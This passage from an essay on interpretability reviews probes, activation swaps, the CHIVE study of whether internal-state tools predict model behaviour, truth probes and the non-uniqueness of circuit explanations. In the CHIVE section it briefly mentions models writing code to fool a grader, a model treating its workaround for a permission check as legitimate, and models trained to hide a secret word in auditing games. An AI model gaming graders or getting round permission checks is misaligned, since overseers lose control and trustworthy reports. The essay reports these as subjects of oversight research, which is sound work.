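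R = max E[value of a move] − E[value of the chosen move],

where E is the average over the positions the model might be in, weighted by the probe's probabilities, and the maximum is over the four moves. In their worked example, going right has an expected value of 2.47 and going up has 3.95. A model that goes right therefore has a gap of 1.48.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes read the position less precisely afterwards. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the model's moves fit its information better without making the information more precise. This inference is weakly supported, because the estimated values it relies on predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, when guessing would get 25%.

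Asking the model direct questions gave simpler evidence. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. But there were only three cases, and the model answered in a separate run, so it may not have used that information when it chose its move. In a larger sample, the researchers recorded 682 changes in the model's favoured move during its reasoning. Its answers about the grid changed between right and wrong in only 14 of them.

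They then intervened in the written reasoning and in the activations. In one text experiment, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, the sentence always changed its choice. When the probability was at least 95%, the sentence changed it 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

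The activation edits had much less effect:

| Edit to the last 12 or fewer tokens of reasoning | Changed the move to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Push along a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Push of equal size in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the activations with the same part from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all the activations at one layer with those from another decision | 20.8% |

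Without the random push, someone might have read the first figure as a small success. It is almost the same as the 3.8% in the maze study, but there the control pushes changed at most 1%.

The negative result is narrower than the study's title might suggest. A probe at this site could predict how *decided* the model was, but the edits were meant to change *which* move it chose. None of them specifically targeted the position, key or door that the earlier probes had read. Replacing all the activations at a layer would have changed any such information there along with everything else, so the edits can't show whether those beliefs guide the model's moves. Okcu and colleagues also had no direction known to steer this model that they could use to check the method. They acknowledge that the information may still have a causal role. The text edits worked better, but they named the move, so the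 model may simply have followed the suggestion.

### One swap for several questions

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They changed a model's internal information about a country and tested whether several different answers would change with it.

The researchers developed a tool called the *Jacobian lens* to find the information. It measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer affects the words the model may produce immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives one direction for every item in the model's vocabulary, such as "France" or "spider". The averaging is meant to pick out directions that generally make a word available to the model, rather than ones that happen to produce it in a single text.

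The main edit swaps an activation's values along two directions. If an activation has a value of 5 along the "France" direction and 1 along the "China" direction, the researchers change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. In one example, they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. After they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

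To check whether the "ant" direction simply contains some of the answer "6", the researchers swapped the answers directly. This worked only at later layers, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had the number. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a new concept produced the answer that fitted it 70% of the time.

#### Reuse across questions

The same swap from France to China changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, as expected. If the model stored a separate answer to each question, one swap would not change all three. This result resembles the example of the six weights, where one edit changed all five comparisons that involved an item.

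The researchers then tried 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly present along its direction.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the strength of each concept in runs without any edit, so the measurement doesn't depend on whether the swap succeeded. This separates their explanation from Sofia's excuse, since she judged an intervention by whether it gave the result she wanted. But they noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and a stronger test would use it to predict which new swaps will fail.

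#### Readable in four tasks, used in two

The study also contains an unusually clear case of information that is readable but not always used. The researchers gave the model passages in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whichever of four tasks the model had to do. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | Changes from Spanish to French |
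| Answer a related question, such as naming an author who wrote in the language | Changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still correct |

The results were similar for eight passages. An output map based only on questions about the language would therefore correctly predict some effects of the swap but mispredict how the model continues the text.

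When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with the corresponding numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not move the line breaks. The model evidently tracked the width in a form that the lens could not read, so, as with the black and white discs, a failed reading does not mean that the information is missing.

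#### A control of equal size

To compare the lens with other ways of finding a concept, the researchers recorded the model's average activation when it was about to discuss the concept. They split this activation into a part that the lens could describe and a remainder, then scaled edits based on the two parts to the same size. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

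They also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position in the text, except those for words the model was about to produce. The strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected simpler tasks such as classifying the mood of a text. The valence direction had failed this kind of removal test before maze training.

The lens finds directions that affect words, so part of its success in changing what the model reports is expected. The effects on reasoning and on several unrelated questions are better evidence. The swap changes which country the later layers work on, but leaves the model's information about France unchanged. The new answers come from information about China that the model already had.

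The lens may be less suitable for maps of quantities because it has one direction per vocabulary item, while a coordinate or a population can take any value. The swaps also worked worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the directions for these words may not match how the model stores small numbers.

Outside researchers can't repeat the edits on Claude because its internals are closed, but some have used the method on other models. *J-Space* (2026), an online explainer, applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B with a similar prompt about the animal that spins webs, and "spiders" ranked first in three of the middle layers. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open model.

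### Moving Lisbon

An experiment using these methods could show whether a model uses its internal geography. A researcher would train probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations for place names, then change the activations for Lisbon so that the probes place it 30 degrees further east. Lisbon is about 500 km from Madrid and 2,850 km from Athens. The new position would be in western Greece, roughly 2,100 km from Madrid and 250 km from Athens.

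Before looking at any answers, the researcher would write down what should change and what should not. The model's answers should now place Lisbon nearer to Athens than to Madrid and put sunrise there about two hours earlier than before. They should still place the city on the Tagus and give the same number of inhabitants. The prediction about the country depends on whether the model computes it from the coordinates or stores it separately, so the hypothesis has to specify which.

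A second probe, trained on different places, should confirm that the push moved Lisbon by about 30 degrees.

The control would be a push of the same size in a random direction. A push of the same size towards the north would be even more informative, because the map predicts a different set of changes for it. Lisbon should then move closer to Reykjavik, while its sunrise should not shift by the amount predicted for the eastward push. The possible results would support different conclusions:

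| Result of the eastward push | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Distances and sunrise change as predicted, other answers stay the same, and the random push does little | The model uses the coordinates for these answers |
| Distances change, but so do the river and the population | The edit changed which city the model was considering |
| The random push changes as many answers in the same way | The edit merely disturbed the model |
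| Distances change, but removing the coordinates from ordinary questions has no effect | The coordinates can steer the answers, but the model normally gets them another way |
| Nothing changes | The model doesn't use the coordinates there, or the edit missed another copy of them |

The first result would still leave open whether the land-or-water map describes the same geography as the probes. The researcher could test this by checking whether the two share the same errors. If both place Madagascar too close to Africa, shifting its position east inside the model should stop the model from proposing lorry routes across the channel.

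## Whether looking inside explains more than reading the outputs

Critics of output maps usually assume that a researcher who looks inside the model will understand it better. Researchers can test this by giving the same question to two investigators, one who sees only the model's outputs and one who can also read its activations.

### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

Some of the best evidence for looking inside comes from *Inside-Out*, which compares how well a model's activations and its output probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers gave three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language model graded the answers.

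The researchers then scored each answer in several ways. Three scores used only output probabilities: the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

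A method's result on a question is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's scores were:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
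| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe beat every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its result was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output score's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. An output map would show those facts as unknown.

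The probe had some advantages in this comparison. It learned from labelled examples, while the output scores did not. The final comparison also included only three output scores and one wording per question. The researchers had dropped the models' self-reported ratings because these did poorly in early tests. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than the other two output scores every time, so a better prompt might narrow the gap further. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, because the method needed too much computation to use on larger ones.

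The probe also needs someone to supply the candidate answers. When the researchers used it to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy was only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answer. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%. Activations can therefore reveal knowledge that an output map misses, but the probe does not explain why Gemma preferred to write "BMW".

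### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's activations helps explain its behavior. They counted an explanation as good if it helped someone predict what the model would do when the prompt changed.

One of their cases involves a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma 3 27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts to explain the program. It claimed, for example, that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it.

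The researchers found thousands of such cases with an automated system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. An Opus agent tries to find the cause by editing the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
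4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues judged claims against the measured effects of the edits rather than the written explanations, many of which were probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The false claims were hard to spot, because each of those edits had seemed promising enough for the agent to try. After they removed vague causes, results that did not repeat and edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

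Another agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In separate runs, it could also consult Gemma's activations up to five times per claim, using one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes in words the activations at a chosen point in the text.
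- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks those activations down into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

The researchers repeated the test with agents from two other companies. The table shows how often a random true claim received a higher estimate than a random false one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
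| Transcript and activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

No tool helped any agent, and two tools made Gemini perform considerably worse. The tools also didn't help when the researchers studied Qwen3 8B instead of Gemma, allowed more or fewer consultations, or had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better ways to use them.

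### Why the tools did not help

Opus did take the tools' outputs into account, and they sometimes improved its estimates. In one early run, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. Opus had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so Opus lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%. The lower estimate was more accurate, because the edit did not change Gemma's recommendation.

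In another case the descriptions misled Opus. A user had asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for its fame and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Its estimate fell from 56% to 32%, but changing the default removed the behaviour completely.

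The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Looser hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Ranking claims by these hints alone placed a true claim above a false one 60% of the time, compared with 77% when using the transcript on the same claims. Adding the hints to the transcript raised its figure by only 0.1 points.

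The descriptions also made Opus predict more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

These results are compatible with those of *Inside-Out*, because its probe was trained on labelled examples to answer the researchers' exact question, whereas the CHIVE tools were general-purpose. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training the tools on data like theirs might help. They also suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would have to study the parameters or the connections between parts of the network.

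The result doesn't show that output maps do better either, because the transcript-only agent had one conversation and a great deal of general knowledge, but no map of Gemma's answers. Changing the prompt and counting the results worked best for finding causes, and the researchers used this method to establish which claims were true.

### How far the negative result reaches

The same kinds of tools had done well in *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and ask an investigator to find it. In one game, the model had learned to keep a word secret. A successful strategy was to see which concepts were active as the model began its reply and choose one that appeared nowhere in the conversation. This worked because training had added a concept that didn't come from the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out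 in the same way.

Most of the behaviours in the CHIVE study were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, uses these tools in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes on the testing of new models. Those reports cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more distinctly. They also include claims about what a model believed, which usually nobody can check.

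In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues argue that such claims often contain an unstated prediction. For example, if a system card reports that a model considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it considered the workaround illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence. They also point out that most case studies in system cards do not show how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

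One defence of the tools is that they suggest explanations for researchers to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had found the cause of some behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had not. The researchers described the four behaviours to two Claude models whose training data predated the publication. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The tools may still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts when nobody yet knows which behaviour needs explaining.

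A model might be able to look inside itself without a tool, with better access to its own internal states than an outside observer has. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Belinda Li and colleagues had found that the same two models did predict themselves better, but in a narrower task where the only edit was to remove a hint.

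The study also excluded steering and copying activations, because these could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Its results are therefore not evidence against successful interventions such as the swap from France to China. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Judea Pearl's distinction between evidence of association, evidence from interventions, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case. By this distinction, the three CHIVE tools provide evidence of association, but Opus had to judge claims about interventions.

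### Folk psychology is also a schema

Researchers have to choose words to describe what they find inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that much of this research relies on *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers list the features that a belief should have, look for an internal state with those features, and call it a belief. Critics who object that output maps sort answers into a schema chosen in advance should object to this method for the same reason.

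The leading example is the *truth probe*, which learns to separate true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones. If it works on new sentences, the model may have an internal marker for what it takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling such a state a belief:

- Accuracy: it should be right about things that we would expect the model to know.
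- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together, so that a sentence and its negation do not both count as true.
- Uniformity: it should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should normally rely on it when producing its output.

Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it did not work reliably on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later found two truth-related directions in the activations, which may explain this. One direction works for both kinds of sentence, while the meaning of the other depends on whether the sentence is negated.

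In a simplified version, let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The first direction carries t and the second carries t × p. For affirmative sentences the two are always equal, so a probe trained only on these has no reason to prefer either. If it adds them together, it computes

t + tp = t(1 + p).

This gives 2 for true affirmative sentences and −2 for false ones, but 0 for every negated sentence. The probe would classify its training data perfectly but do no better than chance on negated sentences such as "China is not bigger than the Vatican". Training on both affirmative and negated sentences solves this, because then only t matches the labels.

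Other repairs have helped. Marks and Tegmark found a direction that worked across several sets of sentences in sufficiently large models. By changing it, they could make a model treat true statements as false or false ones as true. Friedman and Duede accept this as evidence of accuracy and uniformity, but note that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on use unclear.

The direction may still be mislabelled, much as the Othello probes gave different results for "black" and "mine". Most true sentences in a training set are also reasonable and widely believed by experts, so a probe might be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. Researchers can separate some of these properties from truth by using sentences such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which many people wrongly believe.

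A harder problem is to distinguish belief from *acceptance*, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptances can guide behaviour, concern many subjects and be mostly consistent with one another, so an internal state could meet many of the listed conditions for belief without being a belief. Belief responds to evidence, while acceptance can change with the situation and what is at stake.

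To tell them apart, a researcher would keep the evidence the same and change the stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes are precise enough for this, and think that designing the data would be a research project in itself. But such an experiment could use a probe and check whether its reading changed with the stakes. Their argument therefore counts more against how researchers have used probes than against probes themselves.

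The same internal finding can also fit two psychological descriptions. When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, it may select "hat" as the final word while "cat" continues to influence the line. The philosopher Williams took this as evidence that the model was not committed to its choice in the way an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people who intend to do something often have a backup plan.

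They recommend starting with behaviour in many different situations and using *severe tests*, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. Without looking at any activations, the researchers found that the models often changed both their stated views and their choices after debates or further reading.

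Behaviour can also show researchers what to look for inside. Biologists had studied electric fish by applying signals to the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produces much more localised signals. When they applied localised signals themselves, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede's alternative also needs schemas, since someone still has to decide what counts as a stated view or as persuasion. Its advantage is that behaviour in a new situation can show that the description was wrong.

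### Many explanations of one network

Researchers can also find conflicting explanations when they avoid psychological terms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that were small enough to search exhaustively. One computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, including:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

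(A and not B) or (B and not A)

If both inputs are 1, both methods give the answer 0, but the two expressions in brackets are both 1 in the first method and 0 in the second. It seems someone who looks inside a network should be able to tell which method it uses.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that could reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations, for a total of 45,543.

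They then worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each match with an *interchange intervention*, copying activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another and checking whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. 159 matches passed every test, with at least one for each algorithm.

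When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not clearly reduce it further.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem. An interchange intervention needs a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables, and researchers usually allow only linear rules. The paper proves that without this limit, any network can be matched to any algorithm, because a flexible enough rule can carry out the algorithm itself. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, roughly that the activations keep different inputs distinct and that changing them can produce every output.

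They tested this with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They matched an algorithm for this task to language models whose parameters were still random, with 100% accuracy on interchange interventions. These models had learned nothing, so the match gave no more information about them than Putnam's labels gave about his rock.

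Allowing only linear rules avoids this, but it could also miss information that a model stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a rule may be. They found, however, that simpler rules were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. We may therefore learn more about the network from the rule's complexity than from the fact that some rule works.

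### The mechanists' replies

Researchers who study mechanisms can defend considering only linear rules. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite growing evidence that models encode some information non-linearly. Both claims could be true, because a model may not use all the information it encodes.

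Mechanists can also set stricter requirements for an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which adding interventions on single components rules out all but one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit is enough, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

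Large language models may not have the same problem as tiny networks, but Méloux and colleagues think this needs to be shown. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

The most practical reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues made a similar argument when defending a method of editing activations against the objection that it might work through normally dormant pathways. They replied in part that the method's explanations still helped people predict and control the model.

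This is reasonable, but mechanists who accept it can no longer reject output maps just because several mechanisms could produce the same answers. They have to show that internal explanations predict more, or give better control.

### Finding structures before naming them

Another way to avoid imposing human categories is to leave naming until last. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods take a biased sample of a model's internals. A probe for truth or sentiment can find only what its labels describe, and researchers often judge methods that need no labels by whether people can name the results. This bias could explain why models' internals have looked so familiar.

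Pierucci and colleagues separate identifying a structure from interpreting it. A researcher might know where a pattern occurs, when it is active and what happens when someone changes it, without having a word for what it represents. They look for patterns that meet three criteria:

- Researchers can find the pattern reliably across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing it has reproducible effects on the model's computation or behaviour.
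- Attempts to name it produce weak or inconsistent descriptions, although the pattern itself is stable.

Pierucci and colleagues support the idea with a counting argument. If a network has N possible internal states, there are 2^N ways to divide them into two groups, so even ten states allow 1,024 divisions. Human descriptions can pick out only a small fraction of the divisions in a real network. But the network also uses very few of these divisions, and they accept that only experiments can show whether it uses any that people have no concept for.

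Their approach postpones some of the researcher's choices, but someone still has to choose the prompts, the layer, the kind of pattern and the effects to measure. The third criterion is also hard to apply, because people may struggle to name a pattern that merely mixes several familiar things. Researchers can also leave naming until last when they study outputs. Chawla and colleagues found several rankings in models' answers without first deciding what each ranking represented.

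### Scoring both kinds of evidence together

To find out which kind of evidence explains more, researchers would have to use each kind to predict the results of the same interventions without seeing those results. The CHIVE study comes closest, but its agents had no output maps and could not run experiments on the model. Researchers could let the agents experiment on some questions, as long as the test used different ones.

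Suppose four agents are studying what a model knows about geography. The first gets the land-or-water map and may try 20 changes to the prompts. The second gets the activations and may make 20 changes to them. The third gets both the map and the activations, but may still make only 20 changes in total. The fourth sees only a few of the model's ordinary answers, which shows how much an informed reader could guess. All four then predict what the model will do at new locations after changes none of them has tried.

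Some of these changes should alter the prompt, such as giving a position in miles from Paris, and others should alter the activations, such as moving a city's internal longitude. Testing only one kind would favour whoever had practised on that kind. The internal methods should include a probe trained for the task, since the success of *Inside-Out* may have depended on such training.

Critics of output maps should expect the agent with activations to do better even on changes to the prompt, because a description of the mechanism should cover those too. Defenders should expect the map to be enough for changes to the prompt, though perhaps not for changes to the activations. If the agent with both kinds of evidence did no better than the agent with only the map, looking inside would have added nothing for these questions. Existing studies suggest the result would be mixed, with activations helping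 to find facts that rarely appear in the model's outputs, and experiments with prompts better at showing which part of a question led to a mistake.
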